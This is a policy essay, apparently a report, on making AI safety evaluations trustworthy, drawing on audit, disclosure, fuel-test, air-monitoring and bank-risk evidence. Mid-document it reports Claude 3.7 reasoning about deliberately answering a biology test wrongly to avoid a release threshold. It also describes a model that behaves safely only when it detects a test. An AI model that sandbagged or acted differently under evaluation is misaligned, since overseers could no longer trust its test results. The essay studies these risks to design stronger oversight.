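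Taxpayers fund the government testers, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, so neither needs a developer's fee. But both depend on developers for early access to models, as when Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview. A company that dislikes a tester's findings could delay or limit access to its next model. I have seen no evidence that any company has done this, but the possibility gives testers an incentive similar to the one that made Gujarat's auditors lenient.

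Commercial evaluators can face a more direct conflict because, as Dave and colleagues note, their loyalties may be divided when a developer pays them or buys other services from them. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside. Evaluators may need to step aside often, because the field is small and people change employers within it. Ziosi and colleagues report that one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI.

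### Which parts of the Gujarat system AI regulators could copy

Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy for AI, because it works even with only a few evaluators. A public body could charge developers a fee and use it to pay for staff and computing. But plants in Gujarat also had to accept the auditor they were assigned. Central payment would achieve much less if a developer could still refuse access, so evaluators would need a guaranteed right to test the model.

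Random assignment is harder when only two or three teams can competently test, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons. But randomness may matter less than stopping the developer from picking or dismissing its evaluator. A regulator could choose the evaluator, perhaps for a fixed term of several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Mählmann's findings are a reason to limit the term, but a limit alone is not enough. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, which did little good while plants could choose the next auditor.

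A shortage of evaluators also weakens the threat to remove one from the approved list. A regulator with only three audit firms might hesitate more to lose a dishonest one than a regulator with dozens. A regulator with few firms could start with smaller penalties, such as withholding part of the fee.

Back-checks look promising for AI evaluations, but they would need a different design. If a regulator back-checks 20% of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8^10). An AI evaluator might assess only three models a year, and if the regulator rechecked 20% of whole assessments at random, it would have only a 49% chance of rechecking at least one of the three. The regulator would do better to recheck some tasks from every assessment.

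The second team could work on secure computers at the developer's offices and see only the tasks it was repeating, which would limit the risk of leaks. It would also have an advantage over the colleges in Gujarat, because a developer can save the exact version of the model that the first team tested, whereas a factory's pollution varies from day to day.

Chance would still limit what the second team could detect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, and the second team repeats ten of them once each. The team will usually see between one and five successes, so it could catch a score that was badly wrong but not one that was slightly flattering. To catch smaller errors, it would need to run each task many times or examine the first team's complete records for signs of weak elicitation.

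Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because it requires a trustworthy second measurement. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures. In AI, a careful evaluator might get a model to complete a cyberattack that a less skilled back-checker could not reproduce, and a formula like Gujarat's would then penalize the better team. A regulator could instead pay a bonus for finding a dangerous ability that another team had missed, provided that a second team could reproduce the result from the records. Evaluators might still learn to produce whatever the regulator seemed to want, as the research on investor-paid ratings suggests.

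### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have practical reasons for wanting to pick their own evaluators. They know which teams have the skills to test a particular model, and a team that has worked with earlier versions can start quickly, which matters when the model report is due on release day. Developers also have to protect unreleased products and any test results that could help people build weapons. Reputation may keep a chosen evaluator honest. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices.

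Most of these needs can be met without giving the developer a free choice. A regulator could vet evaluators for skill and security, then assign one long before a model is finished, so that the team has time to learn the developer's systems. The developer could object to the assigned team because of a conflict of interest or poor security, and the regulator would rule on the objection and record the reason. As for secrecy, four competing companies have already shown internal evidence to METR, which they do not pay.

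Those companies agreed to take part, however, perhaps because they could approve what METR disclosed. A developer forced to accept an evaluator might provide the required access and little else. The evaluator would then lose help from the developer's engineers, who often know best how to draw out a model's abilities. A regulator could require a minimum level of technical help and let the evaluator report publicly on whether it received that help. If the developer blocked publication of some evidence, the evaluator could still give it to the regulator and say publicly whether that evidence affected its conclusions.

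## Do fixed formats prevent vague reports?

Readers learn little from even an honest evaluation if the developer describes it vaguely. The state laws mostly specify the subjects a developer must cover and leave the wording to the developer. A regulator could instead impose a fixed format that requires particular facts, such as the number of questions in a test and the version of the model tested. American companies' annual reports provide evidence of how open wording tends to work in practice and of the problems a fixed format can cause.

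### Risk warnings in company reports

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began requiring companies to include a section on "risk factors" in their annual reports. Companies had to discuss the main risks of investing in them, but they did not have to estimate how likely each risk was or what it might cost. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes the 2009 section from the gunmaker Remington Arms. Remington warned of economic downturns, acts of God and "additional risks and uncertainties not currently known to us", a warning that almost any manufacturer could have published.

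Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk, because investors may sue a company over a problem it never mentioned. When the SEC moved to trim the risk section, the stock exchange operator Nasdaq and the law firm Jones Day suggested stronger protection against such lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. But generic warnings can count against a company. Investors who sued Credit Suisse over its mortgage losses cited an SEC letter that criticised the bank's risk section, and the bank settled for $70 million.

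Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed almost 76,000 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, and reports became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read. Dyer and colleagues attribute most of the growth to new rules on risk factors, internal financial controls and the "fair value" of assets (roughly what they would sell for today).

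A sentence counted as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least three-quarters of companies used that year. The specificity score measures how often the text mentions particular people, places, organisations, times or numbers. The table gives the median for each subject.

| Subject | Boilerplate | Repeated from the previous year | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 |
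| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 |
| Fair value | 36% | 84% | 19 |
| Everything outside compliance with accounting and disclosure rules | 23% | 65% | 54 |

Risk-factor text contained only a little more boilerplate than ordinary text, but it was far less specific. Text on internal controls was the most formulaic, despite fairly precise rules, because companies and their auditors closely followed the wording of the standard. A regulator that prescribes wording is likely to receive the same wording from every company.

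The risk-factor rule had its largest effect on the companies with the least risk to report. High-risk companies had already been describing their risks voluntarily, so they added little. Low-risk companies added much more, and their text had more boilerplate and fewer informative numbers. Companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the rule, wrote almost no risk-factor text before or after 2005. This suggests that the rule, rather than a general rise in business risk, caused the growth in risk-factor text.

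Campbell and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the same section. Companies that were riskier beforehand wrote more about risk, and those with a particular kind of risk, such as legal or tax trouble, gave that risk more space. Investors also seem to have learned from what companies wrote, because when a company wrote more about risk than its circumstances would predict, its share price tended to fall around publication and to be more volatile afterwards.

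The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Dyer and colleagues measured how companies wrote, while Campbell and colleagues measured how much they wrote about each risk. A company facing several lawsuits might publish three pages of standard legal warnings where its rival publishes a paragraph. The extra length is informative even if every sentence is boilerplate. Dyer and colleagues found that companies with more volatile shares wrote longer risk sections. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one of Dyer and colleagues' findings because their approach was so broad. Campbell and colleagues accept that more specific text could help investors further.

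The rule therefore probably brought out some information, but inefficiently. It would work less well for AI safety reports, because investors can compare the length of risk sections across thousands of companies, while only a handful of developers publish reports on frontier models. A long section on biological weapons might mean that the model is dangerous, or just that the writer was thorough.

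### Small changes in wording

Text that companies mostly copy from year to year can still be revealing when they change it. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared American companies' regular reports with those from a year earlier. One of their measures, the Jaccard similarity, works like this:

similarity = distinct words in both reports ÷ distinct words in either report

Suppose a company wrote "we may face product recalls" last year and "we may face substantial product recalls" this year. The sentences share five of six distinct words, so their similarity is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

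Cohen and colleagues then tracked an imaginary portfolio that bought shares in the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and bet against the fifth whose reports had changed most. In their 2018 working paper of the same name, which covers reports from 1995 to 2014, the portfolio beat the return expected for its risk by 0.34–0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. For changes to the risk-factor section, the figure reached 1.88% a month, but the researchers call their results for individual sections suggestive because they varied with the method. Changes to reports also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies, and 86% of the changes were negative in tone.

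On average, share prices did not react when the reports came out. The medical company Baxter International is an example. In its report for 2009, Baxter warned of "substantial additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump, instead of the previous report's "additional charges", and referred to the pump almost three times as often. Its share price hardly moved when the report came out in February 2010. About two months later, newspapers reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

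Two further results suggest that investors missed the changes because they did not compare the documents. Cohen and colleagues found from the SEC's download records that changes predicted later returns less well when more readers had downloaded both the new report and the old one. Those companies' share prices also reacted more when the new report was published. The effect came mainly from the two-thirds of reports that contained no explicit comparison with the previous year, such as "compared to last year".

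This is a good argument for making AI developers publish a marked-up copy, or redline, whenever they revise a safety framework, particularly as Zhu found that developers' own summaries omit many changes. A redline would take a developer almost no work because it already has both versions. The evidence is indirect, though, since nobody required these companies to publish redlines, and companies that choose to make comparisons may differ in other ways. Redlines can also be long, and the average number of edits in an annual report grew more than twelvefold over the period, so readers would still need the list of material changes that Zhu proposes.

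### What happens when a regulator asks for more

SEC staff also review company reports and send "comment letters" that question unclear or incomplete passages. The letters are public, so a letter to one company shows others what the staff expect. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had received no letter. These companies changed their risk factor disclosures more the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factor disclosures of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

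Brown and colleagues checked whether the changes were useful by removing much of the text that was common to an industry or to companies in general, leaving what was specific to each company. After the SEC sent a letter to the industry leader, companies that had received no letter wrote more of this specific text, which made them less likely to get one. Specific text is not necessarily accurate or complete, and companies may partly have learned what satisfies the SEC, but a warning about a named factory or product is at least easier to check than one about acts of God.

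The letters also seem to affect their recipients. *Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny*, a dissertation, links risk-factor letters to fuller risk disclosure a year later. Bills et al. find that the effects also spread between companies in the same industry that share an audit office. This could also happen in AI, where several developers use the same few outside evaluators. If California or the EU's AI Office published its questions about one developer's vague threshold, other developers would have a reason to fix theirs before their next filing.

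The SEC got more specific text without a new form, by reading the free-form section and asking questions about it. But its staff had to work out what was missing from each report, and a fixed format would make those gaps obvious.

### How STREAM works

STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed format for reports on dangerous capabilities. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The team drew on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They replaced broad questions with narrow ones to make empty answers harder to give. For example, STREAM requires the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, rather than an account of how the developer made the test.

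It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, a sample question, and the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
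| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, the margin of error, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The human comparison group and its scores, or the reason for not having one |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any notable disagreements about it |

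Some of the 28 criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. A human-graded test with a human comparison group, for instance, needs to meet 23, because the other five concern automated grading and tests without such a group.

A reader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. For example, a developer earns half a point for publishing a score with its margin of error, and the full point if it also gives the number of test runs. Readers score each test separately, but they can score the last group of criteria once for all the tests together. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details in an older paper. It loses no points for withholding details that might help an attacker if the report includes a statement from an independent body that has seen them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny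 unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

The elicitation criteria address many of the choices that can lower a model's test score. For full marks, a developer must describe its prompts, tools and any further training in detail, and give the limits on time or tokens. If it tested only an earlier version of the model, it must estimate how much that version's abilities differ from the released model's. It must also disclose whether testers tried to get around the safeguards and how hard they tried.

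Another criterion, on falsification, requires developers to describe what evidence would have shown their conclusion to be wrong. A developer that considers its model safe must describe the results that would have led it to assign a higher level of risk. For full marks, it must also disclose whether it pre-registered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible outside body, though a developer that did not can still get full marks by saying so. Similarly, a developer that never tried other test conditions can still earn the point by explaining why.

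These rules follow from STREAM's purpose, which is to judge the quality of reporting, not the tests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have enough information to see the flaws. They warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe.

### A vague result made checkable

Suppose a developer publishes this invented result: "The model performed below expert level on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and we do not believe it poses a significant biological risk." A report that followed STREAM might contain the following details, which are also invented:

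| Group | What the developer reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test shows whether the model could help a novice fix failed virology experiments. An average above 50% calls for stronger safeguards. | Whether the score crossed the threshold |
| Test construction | The model answered all 120 short-answer questions. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. | Whether the developer left out any questions |
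| Elicitation | Testers used a copy of the released model that they had trained not to refuse, with web search and up to 200,000 tokens per question. | Whether more tokens or better tools raise the score |
| Performance | The average over ten runs was 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51–57%. The best run scored 60%. | Whether a repeat of the test gives a similar score |
| Baseline | Twelve virologists averaged 58%, with an interval of 50–66%. They had internet access but no AI. | Whether the model really did worse than experts |
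| Interpretation | The developer sent AISI the 50% threshold before testing. | Whether AISI has a matching record |

The first half of the original sentence was accurate, since 54% is lower than 58%. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the experts' score, so the test is only weak evidence that the model is worse than they are. Readers of the original sentence could not have known this, or that the model had crossed the developer's own threshold.

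The extra detail also makes it easier to prove that a report is false. People can disagree about whether a risk is "significant", but the developer's records would show whether it had run the test ten times.

### Collecting the facts automatically

A format helps little if developers don't fill it in. Ghosh and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in another form by hand. Their Evaluation Cards (2026) instead collect much of the information automatically from published test results, benchmark papers and model databases. For the median benchmark, the published record filled only 10.7% of the fields.

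The cards also break down each score. If a developer announces that its model scored 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the card can show that the figure comes from the advanced questions in a 500-question version. It also shows who reported the score and whether other people's results differ. This approach exposes missing information without the developer's cooperation, while STREAM can do so only if somebody reads and scores the report. But Evaluation Cards cover AI tests in general, so they include less than STREAM about what would make a result dangerous.

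### Empty answers and outdated tests

Developers can fill in any format without providing much information, as they did with the general disclaimers in many open-weight models' safety sections. Chae and colleagues found that the amount of documentation depended mainly on which company made the model and was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded it. User demand therefore seems unlikely to improve empty answers, and a regulator would have to reject them.

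STREAM is harder to complete with vague answers because many of its criteria require a number or a named method. But some details are compulsory only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has wrongly left one out. STREAM also requires a brief account of other important evidence behind the conclusion, but readers would need a register of tests to know whether that account was complete.

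The greater danger is that writing a format into law could lock in methods that soon become outdated. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it. They already point out that many biology benchmarks are approaching saturation, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. Researchers are turning to uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. Reports on these studies need different details, such as how the researchers recruited participants and how long the participants had to learn, and STREAM's first version does not fully cover them. If a legislature had made that version compulsory in 2025, developers might now be documenting benchmarks that no longer reveal much.

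A law could avoid this by requiring developers to use a format that a regulator updates. The regulator could keep the fields that apply to almost any test, such as the model version, the computing budget and the number of attempts, and revise the rest as methods change. Each revision would make new reports harder to compare with old ones, so the regulator might ask developers to run the old test alongside its replacement for a year.

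## What happens when a firm designs its test or knows it in advance?

A detailed format shows how a developer ran its test, but the developer may still have designed the test to suit the model or prepared the model to pass it. Carmakers, American cities and banks have had similar opportunities. In each case, researchers compared the official measurement with a second one that the firm or city did not control.

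### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each company sold. Regulators calculated a car's emissions from its fuel consumption in a laboratory test. Europe had already used the test's results on labels and in advertisements for about a decade. Carmakers that left their cars unchanged would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car. Several countries, including France and Germany, also began to tax cars according to their emissions in this test.

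In the test, a professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill, at an outside facility that the carmakers funded. According to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019), the rules let carmakers remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over seams, take off the side mirrors and overinflate the tyres. Carmakers could also tune the engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds in the test.

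Reynaert and Sallee compared the laboratory figures with records from a Dutch fuel-card company. The records covered 24 million refuelling stops by 266,000 drivers, mostly of company cars, who typed in their odometer reading each time. For each type of car, the researchers calculated:

gap = (road consumption − official consumption) ÷ official consumption

The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was about 12% for the oldest cars in the records, from the late 1990s, and almost 55% for cars released in 2014. A 2014 car with an official figure of 4 litres per 100 kilometres would actually use about 6.2 litres. The gap rose sharply after the new rules arrived, and it rose for every carmaker. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the apparent improvement since then was false.

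Company-car drivers may drive differently from other people, but this would explain the rise only if the difference had grown over time. The rise was still between 34 and 46 percentage points after several methods were used to account for season, distance, car model and age. The gap did not vary much more between car types than it had before, so a buyer comparing two 2014 cars still got some useful information, but anyone comparing a 2014 car with a 2006 one was badly misled. An AI developer that prepares each new model more thoroughly for the same safety test could create a similar illusion of progress.

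Reynaert and Sallee then simulated who gains and who loses when carmakers exaggerate fuel economy by 5% and buyers believe them. The table shows the effect on buyers, in euros per household per year.

| Effect on buyers | No emissions limit | Limit requiring a 5% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong car | −17 | −17 |
| Change in prices | −7 | +232 |
| Total | −24 | +215 |

Gaming lets carmakers charge more for cars that seem better than they are. When there is a limit, it also saves them the cost of complying, and they pass much of the saving on to buyers. The overall effect on buyers depends on that cost. If carmakers could have improved their engines cheaply, gaming cost buyers €375, because they missed out on improvements worth more to them than the price. Gaming harmed the environment whether or not improvements were cheap, because average fuel consumption was 5–7% higher than it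 would have been with honest compliance.

Customers may therefore have little reason to object to gaming, even after they find out about it. AI customers might similarly get a model sooner or more cheaply because its developer avoided a costly safeguard, while much of the risk would fall on people who never used the model. The limit also roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest, so a stricter rule may also need better measurement.

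Taping over a seam took advantage of loose rules, but Volkswagen cheated by installing software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched them to a low-emission mode (Kovařík et al.). Some smartphones likewise speed up when they run a common benchmark. The EU has since added emissions tests on public roads, where there is no fixed sequence of speeds for software to recognise. But road results are harder to compare because traffic, weather and driving style affect them.

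An AI model might behave differently in a test even if its developer never intended it to. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers to stay below a 50% threshold. It then identified the situation as a possible test of its ethics and answered correctly.

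They also show how much this possibility can weaken a safety argument. Suppose a model that writes insecure code on purpose does so 1% of the time. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is less than one in 20,000, so a clean record looks like excellent evidence that a model doesn't do this. But if the model can tell a test from real use, it can write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code afterwards, so the clean record is almost no evidence of safety.

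### Cleaner air on the days that count

Even a test that nobody can tamper with may mislead if people know when it will happen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites. To save money, it lets many of them take a reading only every sixth day, and it publishes the coming year's schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite images to measure air pollution around these sites on every day of the cycle.

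Satellite readings of particle pollution were 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Nothing else in the economy or the weather is likely to follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that took readings every six days closed.

The average is small because most places had no reason to game the schedule most of the time. A county that breaks the legal pollution limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. When a county's recent pollution was close to that limit, the gap grew to more than 7%, and after a period of clean air it was almost zero. Large gaps were especially likely in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity.

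Local governments seem to have played a part. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. These warnings are useful, but residents needed them just as much on other days.

The satellite is an imperfect check because it measures particles in the whole column of air above a site, and only at about 10:30 in the morning, whereas a ground monitor usually takes a 24-hour average at one location. These differences would matter more if they varied with the monitoring calendar, but there is no obvious reason they would.

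The EPA could have taken the same number of readings on random days. If each day had a one-in-six chance of a reading, a factory that polluted heavily on ten days would have about an 84% chance of being caught at least once (1 − (5/6)^10). Under the published calendar, it could reduce that chance to zero by polluting heavily only on days without readings. The agency had judged that random dates would be too expensive to administer.

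### Banks that estimate their own risk

Carmakers could prepare their cars for the laboratory test but could not change the test itself. Large banks design the models that regulators use to judge them, which makes banking the closest financial parallel to AI developers writing their own evaluations.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, much as a lower score on a dangerous-capability test can spare a developer from adding safeguards. Many banks had more than 100 such models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors struggled to tell which ones understated the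 risk.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's phased introduction of model-based capital rules to compare banks' estimates of default risk. Banks moved their loans to the new system one group at a time, once supervisors had approved the model for that group. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, while the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. The data cover 1,603 German banks, and the paper compares estimates among the 45 that used the new system.

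Under the new system, a bank's estimate of a firm's chance of default affected how much capital the bank needed. These estimates were typically 22–29% lower than those of banks under the old system for the same firm, for example 0.71–0.78% instead of 1%. The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital, and it was larger under a version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required banks to hold €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans.

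The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them. AI regulators could look for a similar inconsistency. If a developer advertises a model as excellent at finding security flaws but says in its safety report that the model is little help to hackers, the regulator should ask the developer to explain the discrepancy.

Banks did not have to falsify numbers for this to happen. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate did not significantly change. The problem was worst for loans that banks made after the rules arrived, perhaps because the models influenced which loans looked attractive. Behn and colleagues conclude that the new incentives made the models less accurate, and they say their paper is not about fraud. This happened even though banks had to use each model internally for at least three years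 before supervisors approved it, and validate it every year afterwards. AI developers' evaluations mostly do not go through such an approval process.

Banks also model the risk of their own trading. They report a "value at risk", a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the model is accurate, losses should exceed the value at risk an average of 0.63 times per quarter. Regulators count these breaches, a check known as back-testing, and raise the capital requirement of banks that have too many.

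Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The reports averaged 0.09 breaches in the calm years before 2007 and 1.52 during the financial crisis, though the overall average of 0.54 looked healthy. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, even after the researchers accounted for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once.

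Begley and colleagues tested whether banks that were short of capital might just have had bad models, using the rule that penalties begin at five breaches in a year. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Model quality is unlikely to drop so suddenly between four breaches and five.

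Back-testing deterred these banks only weakly, because understating risk immediately reduced the capital they had to hold, when capital was most expensive, while any penalty came later. Regulators still use the method. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more after breaches in the second quarter of 2025. Breaches are hard to interpret, however. New American tariffs had caused weeks of extreme market swings that quarter, and even an accurate model would produce two or more breaches in about 13% of quarters if each day were independent.

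An AI regulator could back-test claims about common events. If a developer predicts that its safeguards will stop 99 out of 100 attempts to bypass them, outside testers can soon check this. They cannot do the same for a prediction about mass-casualty attacks, because nobody can wait for enough attacks to measure the rate.

### Testing without notice

Outside tests of AI systems tend to happen shortly before release, when the developer expects them. The developer could add strict filters for the test and relax them a month later. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar case with HP printers, which accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them because HP had programmed a software update to take effect several months after installation.

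To test a released model unannounced, a regulator would need ordinary customer accounts that the developer could not link to the regulator, and a legal right to use them for testing. It would also need the developer to keep a dated record of every change to the model and its safeguards, so that it could find out why a result had changed. The tasks should resemble real work closely enough that neither the developer's software nor the model can easily recognise them as tests.

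The computing would be fairly cheap. At the roughly $10 a run that AISI paid for its hacking tasks, a regulator could run 200 tasks ten times each for $20,000. Doing this on a random date every quarter would cost $80,000 a year. Staff to write realistic tasks and judge the results would probably cost far more. In American air monitoring, too, costs rise more slowly than the number of readings. According to EPA figures quoted by Zou, a site with daily readings cost $41,000 a year, about twice the $21,000 for a site with readings every sixth day.

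Testing through customer accounts has one serious drawback, because the safeguards stay on. The regulator needs the developer's cooperation to test the model without them, or to test a model the company uses only internally. Even then, the regulator could choose the date at random and give a day's notice, or ask for a saved copy of the model from a date it picks afterwards.

### Questions the developer has not seen

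If developers know the questions in a safety test, they can train a model to refuse exactly those questions while still answering similar ones. Held-out tests prevent this by keeping the questions secret. ARC, a reasoning test, has had separate public and private questions since 2019, and by 2024–2025 public, partly private and fully private tests existed side by side.

Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to study the effect of making every public test private. Six simulated developers competed for 51 groups of customers, and 13 tests measured their models. For each test, they compared a model's published score with how well the model served the customers whose needs the test was supposed to reflect. Making the tests private narrowed this gap on ten tests and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on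 the same three tests in all ten runs in which AI models played the developers.

The gap widened on these tests because the private questions weighted skills slightly differently. For example, if a medical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, a model with 50 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning scores 60.5. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the same model scores 65, although it is no more useful to a doctor. Developers in the simulation had invested heavily in reasoning, so a shift towards reasoning raised their models' scores.

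The simulation offers ideas more than evidence about real markets. Dave and colleagues chose how the private questions would differ from the public ones, and when they gave both sets the same mix of skills, secrecy had no consistent effect on any test. They also measured customer satisfaction rather than danger, and left out the internal tests developers use to make safety decisions. But their warning would also apply to a dangerous-capability test. If the secret questions in a biology test rely more on textbook facts and less on laboratory troubleshooting than the public ones, the score may change even without gaming.

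A held-out safety test needs experts to check that its secret questions measure the same abilities as the public ones. It also needs a secure place to run. If an evaluator sends the questions through the developer's ordinary service, the developer could read them and prepare its next model for them. Running the test on sealed equipment would avoid this, but the developer would have to hand over a copy of the model under strict security. Otherwise the evaluator must assume the questions have been exposed and pay specialists to write new ones, which is expensive in a field like virology.

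### Letting outsiders decide how hard to test

Secret questions are of limited use if the developer still decides how many attempts and tools the model gets. In the European fuel test, for example, outside facilities ran the test but carmakers could prepare the cars. American rules specify the condition of the test car and the procedure much more explicitly. A regulator could likewise set a minimum effort for AI tests, but the right minimum would change with each generation of models.

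Letting an outside evaluator set the effort would be more flexible. The evaluator would need a version of the model that rarely refuses, permission to give it tools and train it further, and enough computing power to keep testing until extra effort stops raising the score. It would also need a rule for when to stop, agreed with the regulator rather than the developer. Without this rule, an evaluator with a fixed budget might stop early, and an ambitious one might keep going until it found something to report.

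Outside testing mainly requires time and skilled labour. Further training can take weeks, and few people know how to bring out a new model's full abilities. A developer that has to wait for the result could lose sales to a rival. To shorten the wait, the evaluator could start testing an earlier version and repeat only the most important tests on the final model. The evaluator would then have to check that the final version had not gained abilities that the shorter set of tests would miss.

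### Several teams testing the same model

When several banks lend jointly to one company, each estimates that company's chance of default, so regulators can compare their estimates. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared such estimates from 15 large banks in the United States. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report less risk on the same loans. Estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks could differ by as much as one percentage point, which for a typical loan could change the risk-weighted amount used to set the capital requirement by 33%.

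The low estimates were also less informative, in that they explained the interest rates on the loans less well than the estimates of banks with more capital did. This makes it less likely that the low-capital banks were just more optimistic, because an honestly optimistic bank should still charge interest rates that match its estimates.

But honest estimates can also differ widely. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) looked at more recent reports by large American banks. For a typical borrower, the highest and lowest estimates differed by 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median estimate. Banks gave very different weights to the same facts. In the transport industry, for example, the weight on a borrower's profits varied about fourfold. The paper found no systematic difference between the estimates of banks that were short of capital and those of other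 banks, though it could not rule out some bias.

Federal Reserve Board research found that, for the same portfolio of loans, the bank with the highest estimates of its losses after a default would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because some banks manage bad loans better than others. The German evidence of bias is stronger because it compares, for the same firms, estimates that counted towards capital requirements with estimates that did not.

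A regulator should therefore look for a team whose scores are repeatedly lower than others' on the same models, particularly when a low score benefits whoever is paying. A single low score does not prove gaming. This comparison works better in banking, where Plosser and Santos had almost 15,000 loans to compare, than in AI, where there may be only a few new frontier models each quarter. An AI regulator could partly make up for the small number of models by comparing teams task by task.

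Each team would need to test the same saved version of the model and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may otherwise lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. Averaging the results would be a mistake. If three teams get a model to complete 20%, 35% and 60% of a set of cyberattacks, and the records confirm the highest figure, an attacker as skilled as the third team could presumably reach 60% too.

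Three teams cost roughly three times as much as one and create three opportunities for a leak. Regulators could save money by using one team for routine tests and adding others when a result is close to a capability threshold. Even the possibility of comparison may discourage understatement. Behn and colleagues found less understatement for the few German borrowers with a public credit rating, and they suggest that banks feared supervisors would notice a difference from that rating.

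### Secret tests and public scrutiny

Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in it, such as wrong answers or questions that measure the wrong skill or are far too easy. A secret test gives more power to whoever runs it, and a developer that fails cannot show that the test was unfair. Zou could uncover the problem with air monitoring partly because the monitoring schedule was public.

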